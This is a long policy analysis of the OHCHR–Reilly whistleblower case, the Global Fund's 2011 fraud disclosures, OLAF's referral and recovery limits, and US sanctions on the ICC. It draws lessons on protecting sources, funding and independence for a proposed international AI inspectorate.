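The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, meets in Geneva several times a year. Activists can speak at its sessions, usually after a UN-approved organisation registers them as its representatives. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) runs the Council's secretariat, so its staff can see before a session opens who plans to attend. In 2013, while helping with Council meetings, Reilly learned what some of them did with this information, according to the South China Morning Post's *What to do when the UN human rights office may have violated*.

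Chinese diplomats sent names and asked whether those people were coming, rather than asking for the whole list. The UN Dispute Tribunal's *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023) describes an email of this kind about the Human Rights Council's 22nd session, in 2013. The judge did not name the government that sent it, but she quoted a UN investigator's email about information for "the Chinese delegation". An activist who testified also discussed OHCHR's confirming the attendance of several people, one of whom had a husband in prison at the time.

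A one-word answer is enough to help a government that wants to keep someone from speaking. It confirms what officials only suspected and, if it comes before the session, leaves them time to visit the person's parents.

One defence of the practice is that Council sessions are open and attendance becomes public anyway. The activist answered that he publicised his trips to Geneva only after they were over. This meant his family knew less about his plans, and others had less to use against him.

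### What the UN admits and what Reilly alleges

In November 2020 a UN official told RFA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that names "were occasionally confirmed to States in limited circumstances". According to RFA's *Former UN Official Calls For Probe of Rights Body*, the official also said that OHCHR had taken care not to endanger anyone, that it had stopped the practice in 2015, and that Reilly was wrong to say it continued.

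A journalist later asked the UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, whether OHCHR had made an exception for China alone, as Reilly claimed. He rejected Reilly's description and said that "at no time has any activist been placed at risk", according to Scoop's *Whistleblower Rejects UN Denial That It Handed Names Of Dissidents To China*.

Reilly alleges that the practice was regular and continuing. TRT World (2021) reported her claim that OHCHR had shared the names of Uyghur, Tibetan and Hong Kong dissidents with China. She testified that the UN's lawyers had told the tribunal in earlier hearings that the practice had not stopped. She then went through documents from 2019 and concluded that OHCHR had disclosed the attendance of citizens of other countries without their governments' knowledge. In *Whistleblower on trial*, an account of the June 2023 hearing by the advocacy group UN Watch, she called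 the practice "an ongoing policy" that the UN did not dispute in court.

The judges never determined when OHCHR stopped confirming activists' names to states. In the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2021), the judge held that whether OHCHR had misrepresented its practice was irrelevant because it did not affect Reilly's terms of employment. The judge in 2023 had to decide only whether Reilly had reason to think that activists were in danger. It is therefore safe to say only that OHCHR confirmed names until 2015. For later years, Reilly's testimony about the 2019 documents conflicts with the UN's denial. Neither judgment gives the number of people affected.

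### What happened to activists and their families

The best evidence of harm comes from the activist who testified in 2023, whom the tribunal called W01 for his protection. He said that in 2012 government authorities tried to use his brother to stop him from testifying at the Council. Before another appearance in 2018, his brother, worried about his safety, rang him repeatedly and asked why he could not find a different job. The authorities kept the brother under "city arrest" from February to June 2019. The UN's lawyers did not seriously challenge any of this.

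W01's testimony establishes that relatives of people who spoke in Geneva came under pressure, but not that an OHCHR email caused it. The pressure in 2012 came before the 2013 request that W01 saw in court, and the events of 2018 and 2019 came after the UN says it stopped confirming names. The authorities may have had other ways to learn of his plans, or OHCHR may have confirmed his name on occasions that did not come up at the hearing.

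Reilly and others have also made graver claims that are harder to check. They have said that Chinese authorities threatened dissidents' families and that some relatives were arrested and tortured, according to Fox News' *UN whistleblower fired for calling foul over China*.

The UN official who wrote to RFA said the organisation was not aware of "any evidence whatsoever" of harm. That statement carries little weight, because the 2023 judge found evidence that the UN had never investigated the practice. In December 2019 a member of a panel examining Reilly's complaints told her that its terms of reference excluded the information given to China. The UN's head of management had limited the panel to harassment and abuse of authority.

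### Why nobody stopped it

Reilly first raised the matter with her supervisor, the chief of the branch that served the Council. By her account the supervisor kept avoiding her, and the next manager up told her to trust the supervisor's political judgement. The High Commissioner at the time replied that she did not meet staff of Reilly's rank. Reilly approached the UN's investigators at OIOS in 2013 and 2015, and they refused to investigate. She also reported the practice to two deputy high commissioners, to Zeid in June 2015 and to the Secretary-General in 2018. The UN did not challenge this testimony either.

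Most of these people ran the office she was complaining about, or had run it when it answered the emails. OIOS was the obvious way to bypass them, but it declined the complaint, which then went back to OHCHR.

This could have happened without anyone wishing the activists harm. Part of a secretariat's job is to answer member states' questions, so a request to confirm some names looks routine to whoever opens it. Since 2007 a UN bulletin had classed as sensitive any document whose disclosure was likely to endanger someone's safety. That rule might have made staff stop and think, but they still had to recognise that an attendance list could be such a document, and the judgments mention no rule that gave accreditation details as an example.

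The lack of a specific rule also weakened Reilly's request for protection against retaliation. The 2005 policy, then still in force, covered only reports of a breach of UN rules. In October 2016 the Ethics Office told her that her evidence did not support a reasonable belief that confirming attendance "constituted misconduct". If managers have approved a dangerous practice and no rule forbids it, a procedure designed to catch individual wrongdoers may not find any.

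An AI inspectorate should expect similar questions. A diplomat might ask whether a particular engineer had registered for a meeting, and the official could not know whether answering would put the engineer in danger. A written rule never to confirm attendance would spare the official that decision.

### A finding in her favour that had no effect

In the same October 2016 memorandum, the Ethics Office found that some of Reilly's reports were protected but that she had no prima facie case of retaliation. Six days later, it agreed to reopen her request. In January 2017 a journalist told her he had documents from her file, and she warned the Ethics Office and OHCHR at once. On 1 February the website Inner City Press published the confidential memorandum.

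OHCHR responded the next day with a press release. It did not name Reilly, but it stated that the staff member had "never faced reprisals" and that two investigations had found her claims unsubstantiated. The second statement was not quite accurate, because one investigation had upheld her complaint that her managers had mishandled her performance appraisal. In July 2021 the Dispute Tribunal awarded her $3,000 for the stress caused by the press release and the handling of her harassment complaint. People who ask an ethics office for protection give it a written account of the accusation and the people accused, so a leak from that file is especially damaging. The published judgments do not identify the source of the leak.

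Some decisions went in her favour. In May 2019 the tribunal held that the administration's failure to act on one of her complaints was unlawful, as the South China Morning Post reported. The most important decision came in July 2020 and concerned her transfer within OHCHR in October 2019, which she believed was punishment for reporting that a former deputy high commissioner had misrepresented academic qualifications. The Ethics Office saw no link, but her request for a review eventually reached the head of the UN refugee agency's ethics office. He found a prima facie case and also concluded that retaliation against her had been constant since 2013.

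The UN's head of management rejected the independent reviewer's report in September 2020. According to the UN Appeals Tribunal, she objected that he had reopened matters others had already decided, had not asked the administration for its comments, and had recommended remedies before anyone had investigated. Her objections were reasonable, and the rules did oblige him to hear both sides. But her rejection allowed the organisation Reilly had accused to decide that the reviewer had exceeded his powers.

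The director of the Ethics Office then proposed an outside investigator because he saw at least an appearance of conflict of interest at OIOS. The head of management refused that too and sent the case to OIOS. In January 2021 OIOS decided that there was no prima facie case to investigate because the reviewer had overstepped.

The Dispute Tribunal acknowledged in 2023 that no provision gave the head of management power to reject the report. It called this a gap in the rules but upheld her decision as reasonable. On appeal, the judges found that the power was implied, according to the UN's official summary. Management can now set aside a future reviewer's finding of retaliation if it has reasonable grounds to say that the review went too far.

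### The dismissal

On 10 June 2020 the head of management told Reilly in writing that she was not authorised to contact member states or the media about her complaints. A deputy high commissioner repeated the instruction eight days later and asked her to delete recent posts. Reilly considered the order illegal. She wrote to European Union and national representatives, gave at least ten interviews, and posted or reposted more than 300 messages on Twitter.

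On 30 July 2021 the UN sent her formal allegations of misconduct, and the tribunal issued its $3,000 judgment. The Ethics Panel also sent her a message that day which, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Open Letter to UN Secretary General*, retrospectively removed her protected status. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove that these actions were coordinated.

The UN dismissed her that November, with compensation for the lack of notice and half her termination indemnity. It said she had committed serious misconduct by communicating with outsiders without authorisation and against direct instructions. It did not base the dismissal on her original report.

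The tribunal upheld the dismissal in November 2023 but rejected part of the case against her, holding that her letters to governments and to the EU were protected. It found that she had reason to believe they were necessary to prevent a threat to activists' safety, that she had waited far longer than six months for a written answer to her internal reports, and that nobody had paid her for the letters. The judge added that management could not take away her right to send them by ordering her to stop.

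The judge treated the interviews and posts differently. She described them as a campaign "to vilify and denigrate the Organization", in which Reilly accused officials of complicity in genocide and called for cuts to UN funding. The judge held that this was not reporting, so the policy did not cover it. The distinction has some logic, since a foreign ministry can act on a letter about its own citizens, while a tweet accusing named officials of international crimes may seriously harm them before anyone has checked the claim. But some of the interviews concerned the same practice as the letters. A whistleblower who has had no answer inside the UN since 2013 may also doubt that a letter to a government will achieve much without publicity.

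The disciplinary investigation was flawed. One panel member had abused an earlier investigation to retaliate against a staff member. The panel interviewed none of Reilly's witnesses and did not consider her reasons for going outside the UN. Reilly turned down eight invitations to an interview. The judge found that the UN had violated her right to due process but that this did not change the outcome, because the tribunal had now weighed the evidence that the panel ignored.

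Reilly lost three further appeals in 2025. They concerned the handling of her complaints against two OHCHR officials, the rejection of the reviewer's report, and the later course of her retaliation case. The United Nations (2025) records that the last was dismissed in a judgment published on 30 July 2025. None was an appeal against the 2023 judgment on her dismissal.

### Rules on reprisals

The UN uses the word "reprisals" for punishment of people outside the organisation who cooperate with it, such as W01 and his brother. At the Human Rights Council's request, the Secretary-General has reported on such cases every year since 2010. In October 2016 he appointed the assistant secretary-general for human rights to lead the UN's response. That official belongs to OHCHR, so the appointment would not have given Reilly anywhere new to take her complaint.

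The UN's 2025 report contains new allegations from two dozen countries, including China, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *UN report highlights China’s targeting of human rights defenders abroad* (2025). The cases include two Hong Kong pro-democracy activists and a Uyghur linguist. Publicity may make some governments more careful, but a family under pressure may not want its case in a public document, so the report probably omits some of the most frightened people.

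These measures address what states do to activists, mostly after the harm is done. On the UN's own conduct, activists deciding whether to register for the next session have to rely on OHCHR's assurance that it stopped confirming names in 2015. They would have more to rely on if the UN published a rule against confirming names and let someone outside OHCHR check that staff followed it.

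## How the Global Fund's published fraud findings cost it donors in 2011

The Global Fund was far more open about its failings than the UN human rights office was. Its inspector general investigated fraud in its grants and posted the findings online. In 2011 several governments withheld money because of his findings, and in November 2012 the Board dismissed him.

### How auditors found the fraud

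John Parsons became inspector general in 2007. The best-documented case from his time was in Mali. According to the OIG report published with the Global Fund's *Cover note for the OIG Investigations Report* (2011), it began when an outside auditor working for the health ministry raised concerns. The ministry then discovered that the accountant in charge of the Fund's malaria and tuberculosis grants had forged cheques to himself and falsified bank statements. In October 2009 the OIG's own auditors found serious weaknesses throughout the programmes' accounts, and its investigators took over in February 2010.

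The ministry had found losses of $304,000, which it repaid. The OIG found 17 times as much, $5.2 million, which was 53% of the $9.7 million it examined. About $4.1 million of this was fraud, and the rest was mostly spending with no supporting documents. Investigators scanned more than 50,000 pages and found over 10,000 fake documents. Someone had painted over entries on bank statements with correction fluid, so the totals no longer added up. Investigators also interviewed nearly 1,000 people, and several suppliers admitted forging paperwork or giving officials blank invoices.

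The OIG's country audits covered Djibouti and Zambia as well as Mali. Most of them gave enough reason for a formal investigation, according to *Most OIG Country Audits Result in Fraud Investigations* by Aidspan, an independent organisation that monitors the Fund. It is less clear how the Mauritanian case began, though Garmaise (2011) reported that the OIG saw patterns of fraud there similar to those in Mali. Some other work, including an inquiry into organised thefts of malaria drugs, began with allegations.

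The Mali report mentions no informant, but there may have been one. An office protecting a source would have good reason to start its published account with an audit.

### From a progress report to a scandal

Under a November 2009 policy, the Fund intended to publish all of the OIG's audit and investigation reports. It also announced its response to the fraud in Mali. When it suspended grants there in December 2010, its executive director, Michel Kazatchkine, said "we take public action to stop it" (Global Fund, 2010).

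The Associated Press (AP) ran its story the following month, and CBS News' *AP: Fraud Plagues Global Health Fund* carried it. By the count of Aidspan's Rivers, in *corruption by Global Fund grant implementers*, nearly 200 American outlets and 50 elsewhere picked it up. It gave these figures for the four worst cases:

| Country | What the OIG questioned | What the Fund or the country did |
| --- | --- | --- |
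| Mauritania | $4.1 million, or 67% of an HIV grant; also 67% of the $3.5 million examined in tuberculosis and malaria grants | The Fund sought repayment |
| Mali | $4 million, or 36% of spending on tuberculosis and malaria (the later final report put the loss higher) | The Fund halted grants worth $22.6 million; police arrested 15 people |
| Djibouti | Almost $5.3 million, or about 30% of what investigators examined | The Fund sought repayment |
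| Zambia | $3.5 million without documents; one accountant stole $104,130 | The Fund put the UN in charge of the health ministry's grants and sought $7 million |

The Fund replied that the story contained "no new revelations", according to PBS's *Global Fund responds to corruption reports*. The Fund had already disclosed the cases, but few people outside the aid world would have read its disclosures.

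The Fund was seeking $34 million from the four countries, about 0.3% of the $10 billion it had spent since 2002. According to KFF, the Fund pointed out that the OIG had found grave misuse in only four of the 145 countries with grants. But the OIG had examined only a small part of the spending, so the true losses were probably higher. Associated Press' *Global Fund to make losses public* (2011) describes an internal chart that was a better guide. In 12 countries where the OIG had reviewed almost $576 million, an average of 8% had gone on fraud, undocumented spending or unauthorised spending. That is more than 20 times the 0.3% the Fund was seeking to recover, but far below the two-thirds in the headlines. The Fund did not release the chart, so the public saw the worst cases without the average.

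### Donors, the panel and the funding freeze

Sweden had suspended its annual contribution of $85 million before the AP story appeared, citing irregularities that the Fund itself had uncovered. The OIG's findings could therefore lose the Fund a donor even without worldwide headlines. After the story, Germany suspended its support, including $270 million pledged for 2011, according to International Business Times' *Global health fund rocked by scandal; Germany suspends payments*. By May, Germany, Denmark and the European Commission were withholding €315 million ($457 million), about 13 times what the Fund was trying to recover, while they waited for reviews of the Fund's controls.

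In March the Fund set up an independent panel to reassure donors. Michael Leavitt, a former US health secretary, and Festus Mogae, a former president of Botswana, led the panel, which reported in September. Associated Press (2011) quoted its finding that the Fund's secretariat "has bred a culture of passivity in grant management". Some health ministers regarded the grants as someone else's responsibility. The panel recommended simpler applications, stronger financial oversight and a proper system for managing risk, according to Global Fund (2011). Aidspan's *High Level Panel Expresses Strong Opinions On Many Global Fund Issues* reported that the panel said it had found no problem the Fund could not fix.

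The Board adopted the report within a week and acknowledged "significant weaknesses of fiduciary control and financial oversight" in the Global Fund's *High-Level Independent Review Panel* (2011). On 31 October the Fund released 12 more OIG reports, which identified $18.8 million in new losses on top of about $44.2 million found earlier, according to Aidspan's *OIG Releases 12 New Audit and Investigation Reports*.

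A shortage of money then forced the Fund to stop making new grants until 2014, and Kazatchkine resigned in January 2012. PMLive traced the shortage to donors who withheld money over the losses, but that is probably only part of the explanation. *Turning the Page from Emergency to Sustainability* (2011), the High-Level Independent Review Panel's report, opens with a chapter on the "New Economic Reality". Governments were short of money after the financial crisis, and some might have given less even without the fraud findings. The freeze also affected countries where nobody had found any fraud.

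### The money and the suspects

Mali still owed $4.9 million when the OIG published its report in June 2011. By then the Fund had replaced the organisations that ran the grants and ended one grant. It later adopted a "two-for-one penalty" for unreasonably late repayment, according to HuffPost's *Speak Out Now Against Corruption*. This presumably means a country loses two dollars for each dollar it fails to return.

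Mali's president appointed a judge to investigate in the summer of 2010, midway through the OIG's inquiry. The OIG gave the judge its evidence and helped with computer forensics. The authorities detained at least 15 people, mostly programme managers but also business owners and bank employees. None of them had stood trial when the OIG published its findings. The sellers of some overpriced computers had reportedly fled the country. Mali's health minister resigned without explanation two days before the audit became public, the AP reported, though that alone does not implicate him. Mauritania also opened a criminal investigation.

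### Two accounts of a dismissal

The Board dismissed Parsons on 15 November 2012, at the meeting where it was also choosing a new executive director. It said a careful review had found his performance "unsatisfactory" (Kinyanjui, 2012, *Global Fund Board Fires Inspector General*). The Board relied on a performance review, an outside peer review of his office's audit work and a report by its Audit and Ethics Committee. It also declared its "full support for an independent and strong Office of the Inspector General", KFF reported.

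Parsons's supporters believed he was fired for finding too much. AIDS Healthcare Foundation's *AHF Blasts Global Fund for "Hatchet Job" In Firing Inspector General* (2012) said the Board had not welcomed his scrutiny. The Government Accountability Project, which campaigns for whistleblowers, gave a more specific account based partly on documents it had obtained from the US government. Congress had made 15% of the American contribution conditional on the secretary of state certifying that the OIG worked without interference. In the summer of 2012 Parsons was reluctant to confirm this, saying that the chair of the audit committee was interfering. Without his confirmation, the Fund could have lost $130 million. After his dismissal, the State Department issued the certificate and the Fund received the money.

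The group also reported that a committee member said the chair had pressed members to support the dismissal, and noted that nobody outside the Fund had seen the committee's report or the performance evaluation. The group's account is partisan, and the sequence of events does not prove why the Board acted, but outsiders could not test the Board's account either.

The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled in February 2016 that Parsons's dismissal was unlawful. Lloyd, in *ILO Administrative Tribunal Upholds Appeal by Former Inspector General John Parsons*, reported for Aidspan that the judges called the process "fundamentally flawed". The Board had the power to dismiss him for poor performance, but it left the assessment to a committee that had no authority to make it, and it gave him no proper warning or adequate chance to improve. The Fund had to pay him 150,000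 Swiss francs for the harm to his reputation and dignity, plus his lost salary up to his expected retirement in June 2016, less what he had earned elsewhere.

In FICSA's *Tips and Information Newsletter* (2016), Parsons's lawyer said that his client was really dismissed for his independence and that the tribunal had found defamation. But Lloyd reported that the judges rejected Parsons's claim of malicious defamation, though they held that the Fund's news release had damaged his reputation and breached his privacy. By Lloyd's account, the ruling concerned how the Board had acted, so it didn't establish whether Parsons was bad at his job or whether the Board wanted to silence him.

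In June 2011 the Board's chair publicly praised the Mali investigation, and Parsons stayed for another 17 months. That doesn't fit the simplest account of retaliation, in which the Board punished him for the 2011 scandal. The argument over the American certificate came much closer to his dismissal. Congress intended the condition to protect the inspector general, but it also meant that an honest complaint from him could cost his employer $130 million. An AI inspectorate whose funders want a similar assurance could let its chief inspector report interference to them in private, and have someone else decide what happens to the money.

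### Did the Fund suffer for being open?

The Fund's spokesman, Jon Liden, told the AP that "the messenger is being shot to some extent", and that the Fund's corruption problem was no worse than that of similar institutions. Nobody could check that comparison, because, as Associated Press (2011) noted, few if any other large aid organisations published so much. The UN Development Programme, which managed some of the Fund's grants, would not even show Parsons its internal audits, which he said stopped him from investigating in more than two dozen countries. A donor that moved its money to a more secretive organisation would hear about less fraud but might well be paying for just as much.

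Even so, donors had reason to worry beyond the bad headlines. Aidspan reported that in Mali, five checks had missed the fraud for six years and the accountant had a history of financial crime. The local firm that monitored spending had repeatedly warned of missing documents and poor oversight, but neither it nor the Fund's staff treated these problems as signs of possible theft. A critic in the Hudson Institute's *Key donors reassess contributions to the Global Fund amid its sharp denials* complained that organisations had received billions of dollars partly to provide oversight and had still missed what was evident to the inspector general.

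The case for publication is that private warnings had already failed. The OIG thought the Fund's staff had little incentive to look for fraud and recommended that the Fund reconsider judging them by how much money they paid out and how quickly. The Fund created the panel only after the AP story, so publicity probably brought reform sooner than a confidential report would have. Martin Dinham, then the Board's chair, wrote that the Mali case had contributed to the largest reform of grant management in the Fund's history. He had an interest in saying so, but the Board accepted the panel's criticisms.

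Some later evidence suggests that financial controls have improved. In an audit of ten countries with serious security problems, including Mali, Global Fund (2026) found "robust" checks on finances and low or moderate remaining financial risk. Much else had changed in 15 years, so the audit can't show how much of the improvement was due to the scandal. Checks on other parts of the grants were weaker. In the same countries, monitors had cancelled half of their planned checks on health programmes and 41% of those on supply chains, mainly because travel was too dangerous.

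The Fund might have kept the benefits of openness and lost fewer donors if it had published its average losses alongside the worst cases. An AI inspectorate could do this by inspecting a random sample of data centres as well as suspicious ones, so that readers could tell whether a breach was typical. It would also need income that donors could not stop at will, such as fixed dues under the treaty. Otherwise it could lose funding for uncovering breaches, and would look successful if it found nothing.

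### What the Fund publishes now

In May 2011 the Board considered publishing less. Parsons warned that this could look like "a purposeful effort to suppress material information". In March 2013, four months after his dismissal, the Board narrowed the rules so that the OIG could publish reports on countries but not on the Fund's own headquarters. It reversed this a year later, according to Aidspan.

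The OIG published 13 reports in 2025, most of them audits and reviews. Six of the cases it closed that year led to full investigation reports. It had published four of those by the time of its annual report and expected to publish the other two. When a grant recipient investigates its own case, the OIG shares the lessons with the Fund's staff in briefing notes instead. The inspector general now declares each year whether anyone has interfered with the office's work, and she reported no interference for 2025.

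The inspector general can delay a report, black out parts of it or restrict who receives it, but only in exceptional cases and in coordination with the leaders of the Board and its audit committee. The Global Fund's published policy allows this to protect the Fund "and its stakeholders", which could presumably include a reporter in danger. Under an earlier version, also on the Fund's website, Board members received each final report a week before the public. Both versions require them to keep it confidential until publication. These rules matter to a reporter because governments that receive grants have seats on the Board.

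The Mali report shows that it is hard to conceal someone's identity by removing their name. It refers to suspects by letter, but it describes "Individual A" as the ministry accountant who managed the Fund's grants, so his colleagues would have recognised him at once. The same treatment would not protect a storekeeper who had reported missing malaria tests. A safer report would leave the storekeeper out, start with the comparison of invoices and deliveries, and omit any detail that only he could have known.

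## When only a state can act on a finding

The Global Fund could stop Mali's grants and publish what it had found, but only a Malian court could send the accountant to prison. All five bodies face a similar limit. OLAF may need national officers to enter locked premises, national prosecutors to bring charges, and ministries or customs offices to collect money. The World Bank and the Global Fund can demand records from the firms they pay, but they cannot demand them from those firms' banks. The UN can dismiss an employee whom OIOS has caught stealing, but only a state can prosecute him. The ICC needs states for almost everything, as its failed cases in Kenya showed.

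### What OLAF can check on the spot

How much help OLAF needs on a visit depends largely on whether the firm has taken EU money. OLAF (2026) describes an investigation of two linked companies in Norway that had claimed more than €2.9 million for research projects. When investigators visited, the companies could not produce adequate records. This was sufficient grounds for recovery, because a company must document the costs it claims. OLAF recommended recovering all the money the companies had received, more than €2.2 million. About €700,000 more was never paid out.

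An exporter that has received no grant has no obligation to let OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, into its premises. To trace the origin of a shipment of e-bikes, OLAF had to work with the Indonesian authorities, who could get it into the exporters' premises. Most of the parts were Chinese, so the importers owed higher duties. If Indonesia had preferred to protect its exporters, OLAF would have had little but shipping data. Inside the EU, a firm that refuses entry may have time to remove evidence from its files while a national judge considers whether to let OLAF in.

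### What happens to OLAF's recommendations

Each year OLAF asks the recipients of its financial recommendations what they have done in response. The table shows what happened to three other kinds of recommendation it made from 2021 to 2025.

| Recommendation | Who decides | Issued | Decided so far | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judicial | National judicial authorities | 145 | 73 | 27 indictments |
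| Disciplinary | EU institutions and agencies | 107 | 65 | The institution chooses the penalty |
| Administrative | Mostly the European Commission and its agencies | 271 | 147 | About 45% of those decided carried out, fully or partly |

The 27 indictments are 37% of the decisions but 19% of the recommendations. The 46 decisions that produced no indictment don't prove that a state was shielding anyone. A prosecutor has to prove a crime, often including intent, while OLAF can recommend recovering money over an unintentional irregularity. Some prosecutors may also be reluctant to charge a powerful local politician. The totals don't show how often each reason applied. An OLAF request does not oblige national authorities to prosecute, as the EU's courts made clear in the Tillack affair.

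The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) has taken over much of this work. OLAF now sends judicial recommendations mainly to Denmark, Hungary and Ireland, which have not joined the EPPO, and it issued only 11 in 2025. It sent 93 reports to the EPPO that year, and 59% of them, about 55, led to an investigation there. The 59% can't be compared directly with the 37% for indictments, because opening an investigation is much easier than securing an indictment.

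Less information travels in the other direction, from the EPPO to OLAF. Sandulli, Ardizzone and colleagues, in *Policy Brief*, summarise a European Court of Auditors audit which found that the EPPO dropped 681 investigations between 2022 and 2024 and told OLAF about only 5% of them (roughly 34). A case that is too weak for a criminal trial may still be strong enough to recover the money, but OLAF cannot pursue a case it has not heard about. A reporter whose information went to the prosecutors may therefore see no action taken, even if the information was true.

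Recovery is slow too. OLAF recommended that others recover €8.3 billion between 2016 and 2025, and they have recovered €5.9 billion (71%). On average, 55% of financial recommendations are still in progress after five years, and 32% after ten. Companies go bankrupt or disappear, and some debts cost more to collect than they are worth. In poorer countries, officials may hesitate to penalise one of the few contractors able to do the work. Member states have a stronger reason to pursue importers for unpaid customs duties, because the EU can sometimes take the missing amount from the state's budget.

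OLAF also has to wait for the Commission and its agencies to act, since they received 94% of the administrative recommendations. Sandulli and colleagues suggest turning OLAF into an agency that could order recoveries or impose sanctions itself, which would remove some of the waiting. But a firm that OLAF punished directly would presumably be entitled to see the evidence against it, as firms are at the World Bank, and that would make it harder for OLAF to keep its sources confidential.

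### Where a referral can expose the reporter

A 2025 case shows how a referral might work without identifying the source. Somebody alleged that an organisation in Spain had written the requirements for a staff training contract to suit one bidder. OLAF found that the requirements mirrored that bidder's services, and recommended recovering €266,000. Anyone with the requirements and a description of those services could repeat the comparison, so whoever received the recommendation would not need to know who had complained.

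Suppose, though, that the source was a clerk in the office that ran the tender. The first danger comes when OLAF asks the national authorities for help, because they can infer from a request about one contract that someone has reported it. Each member state has an anti-fraud coordination service that works with OLAF. Malta's is in the Office of the Prime Minister, Bulgaria's in the interior ministry and Hungary's in the tax and customs administration. According to Sandulli and colleagues, EU law also has no common definition of the "competent authority", so the clerk can hardly predict who will read the request.

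The file itself can also reveal who the clerk is. In 2025 OLAF introduced AI tools for several tasks, including anonymising reports. Software can easily delete a name, but someone who knows the office still has to check for other details that identify the clerk.

Keeping copies of a report in more than one place adds to the risk. EU institutions must report suspected fraud to both OLAF and the EPPO, so both may hold one person's account. The auditors want a shared system for handling allegations by the end of 2028, which should stop reports getting lost but may let more officials see them.

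After the handover, OLAF no longer controls who questions the clerk's colleagues or what the defence sees. The World Bank removed names from the Padma Bridge material for this reason. An AI inspectorate could reduce the earlier risks if its treaty required each state to name a contact office separate from the ministry that promotes that state's AI industry. The inspectorate would also need permission to bypass that office when a report concerned the government itself.

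### Arrest warrants that states do not carry out

The ICC's most prominent suspects are still free. Its judges have issued warrants for Russian President Vladimir Putin, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former Israeli defence minister Yoav Gallant. Yeni Safak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'* reports that the court's president, Tomoko Akane, told the UN General Assembly in November 2026 that the court could not execute warrants without states' help.

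In late July 2026 Netanyahu flew to Washington over several ICC member states. *Obligations, up in the Air?* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) raises the question of whether they were obliged to arrest him when he entered their airspace. Whatever the legal answer, a government would have had to force down a plane carrying a prime minister to the White House, and none did.

The court does get some suspects. Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, is on trial in The Hague over killings during his "war on drugs". A government had to hand him over, and governments probably find that easier once a leader has lost office. People who give evidence against a serving president may therefore have to keep it secret for many years, while he still controls the police.

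A warrant may also come to have legal force in fewer states. Akane said that six states had given notice of withdrawal during the court's latest reporting year and another had since taken steps to leave. Withdrawal does not cancel duties that arose during membership, but a government that is leaving seems unlikely to make a difficult arrest.

### American sanctions on the court

The United States, which never joined the ICC, has refused to cooperate with it and has also sanctioned its officials. On 6 February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order authorising sanctions over the court's efforts to prosecute Americans, or citizens of allies such as Israel that have not accepted its jurisdiction. The government first sanctioned the Prosecutor, Karim Khan, and later judges, two deputy prosecutors and Palestinian human rights organisations, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions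 the International Criminal Court Itself*.

By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned 17 people and organisations, apparently 13 judges and prosecutors, three Palestinian groups and a UN human rights expert. Akane and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer, were added in August, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). Seye's inclusion matters to the rest of the staff because he is an employee who works on cases, not one of the court's leaders.

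Sanctions can close a person's bank accounts, block payments, cut off digital services and bar entry to the United States, as Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains. Human Rights Watch is suing to overturn the sanctions, but this list mostly describes how they work. Banks outside the United States often comply too, because they could otherwise lose access to the American banking system.

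On 9 October 2026 the US government sanctioned the court itself. Americans and American companies may no longer give it money, goods or services without a licence. The main licence allows much of the court's ordinary business to continue until 7 April 2027, and other licences cover software and cloud services, pensions and detainees. The worst effects were therefore still to come in early December.

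Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC* warns that the restrictions could disrupt staff pay, investigations abroad and witness protection. A family that the court has moved to another country may depend on it for rent and could lose their home if one transfer is blocked. American firms must also report to the US Treasury any court property they hold, so a payment to a witness through an American bank could be reported.

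According to the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), the six months are meant to give member states time to address American concerns. Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump* says US officials reportedly want the court to drop its investigation of Israeli leaders and want member states to amend the Rome Statute to exempt members of the Trump administration from prosecution. Only the member states can make that amendment.

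The court had prepared by moving office computers from Microsoft software to open-source alternatives and making new arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026). The EU's Blocking Statute can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urged the European Commission to activate it for the ICC before the licence expires. The Commission had not done so by 2 December, when member states were meeting in The Hague.

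The statute might not be enough, because a bank caught between European and American law could cite a commercial reason for closing the court's account, and its real motive would be hard to prove. Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights therefore want the court to have an account at the European Central Bank, which is less vulnerable to American pressure than a commercial bank.

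The sanctions also affected people who wanted to give the court information. The 2025 order bans services for the benefit of a sanctioned person, and submitting evidence to the Prosecutor might count as one. Someone could ask the Treasury for an individual licence, but that would reveal the contact to the US government. On 23 November 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, held that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers people and groups who submit evidence to the ICC. *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* (Russak-Hoffman, 2026) reports that he intended to extend the protection to everyone permanently. The government may still appeal. On the same day Furman ruled that Trump had the authority to issue the order, but he let three ICC judges continue their claims that the secretary of state had applied it arbitrarily.

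An AI inspectorate would be exposed to similar pressure, and might buy its cloud services from the companies it inspects. It would be safer if it had a public bank account and software it could run itself before it made its first finding against a powerful state.

### What a body can do alone

Refusing to pay is the strongest measure an international body can take without a state's help. Over the ten years to 2025, OLAF recommended withholding €873 million that had not yet been paid out. It reports that practically all of this was saved, while 71% of the money it wanted back was recovered. The gap could be smaller than it looks, because OLAF may count a warning as a success. But keeping money is clearly easier than retrieving it from a bankrupt company. Similarly, an AI inspectorate would have more influence if developers needed its approval before a large training run than if it could only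 object afterwards. It would still need states to stop a developer that went ahead without approval.

Acting alone is also faster. The World Bank cancelled its credit for the Padma Bridge 15 months after taking the allegations to the Canadian police, whereas the criminal case took almost six years and ended in acquittals. But the Bank acted before any court had tested the evidence, and the cancellation affected everyone who would have used the bridge.

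Debarment is more precise because it affects only the firm and its affiliates. It works well against an engineering company that depends on development projects, less well against one with many private customers, and hardly at all against an official who took a bribe and does not bid for contracts. OLAF can only recommend a similar exclusion from EU funding.

Dismissal removes a dishonest employee's access to money and files, but he may keep what he stole, and someone close to retirement may not mind leaving. Dismissal also depends on managers, and EU institutions had reached decisions on only 65 of OLAF's 107 disciplinary recommendations.

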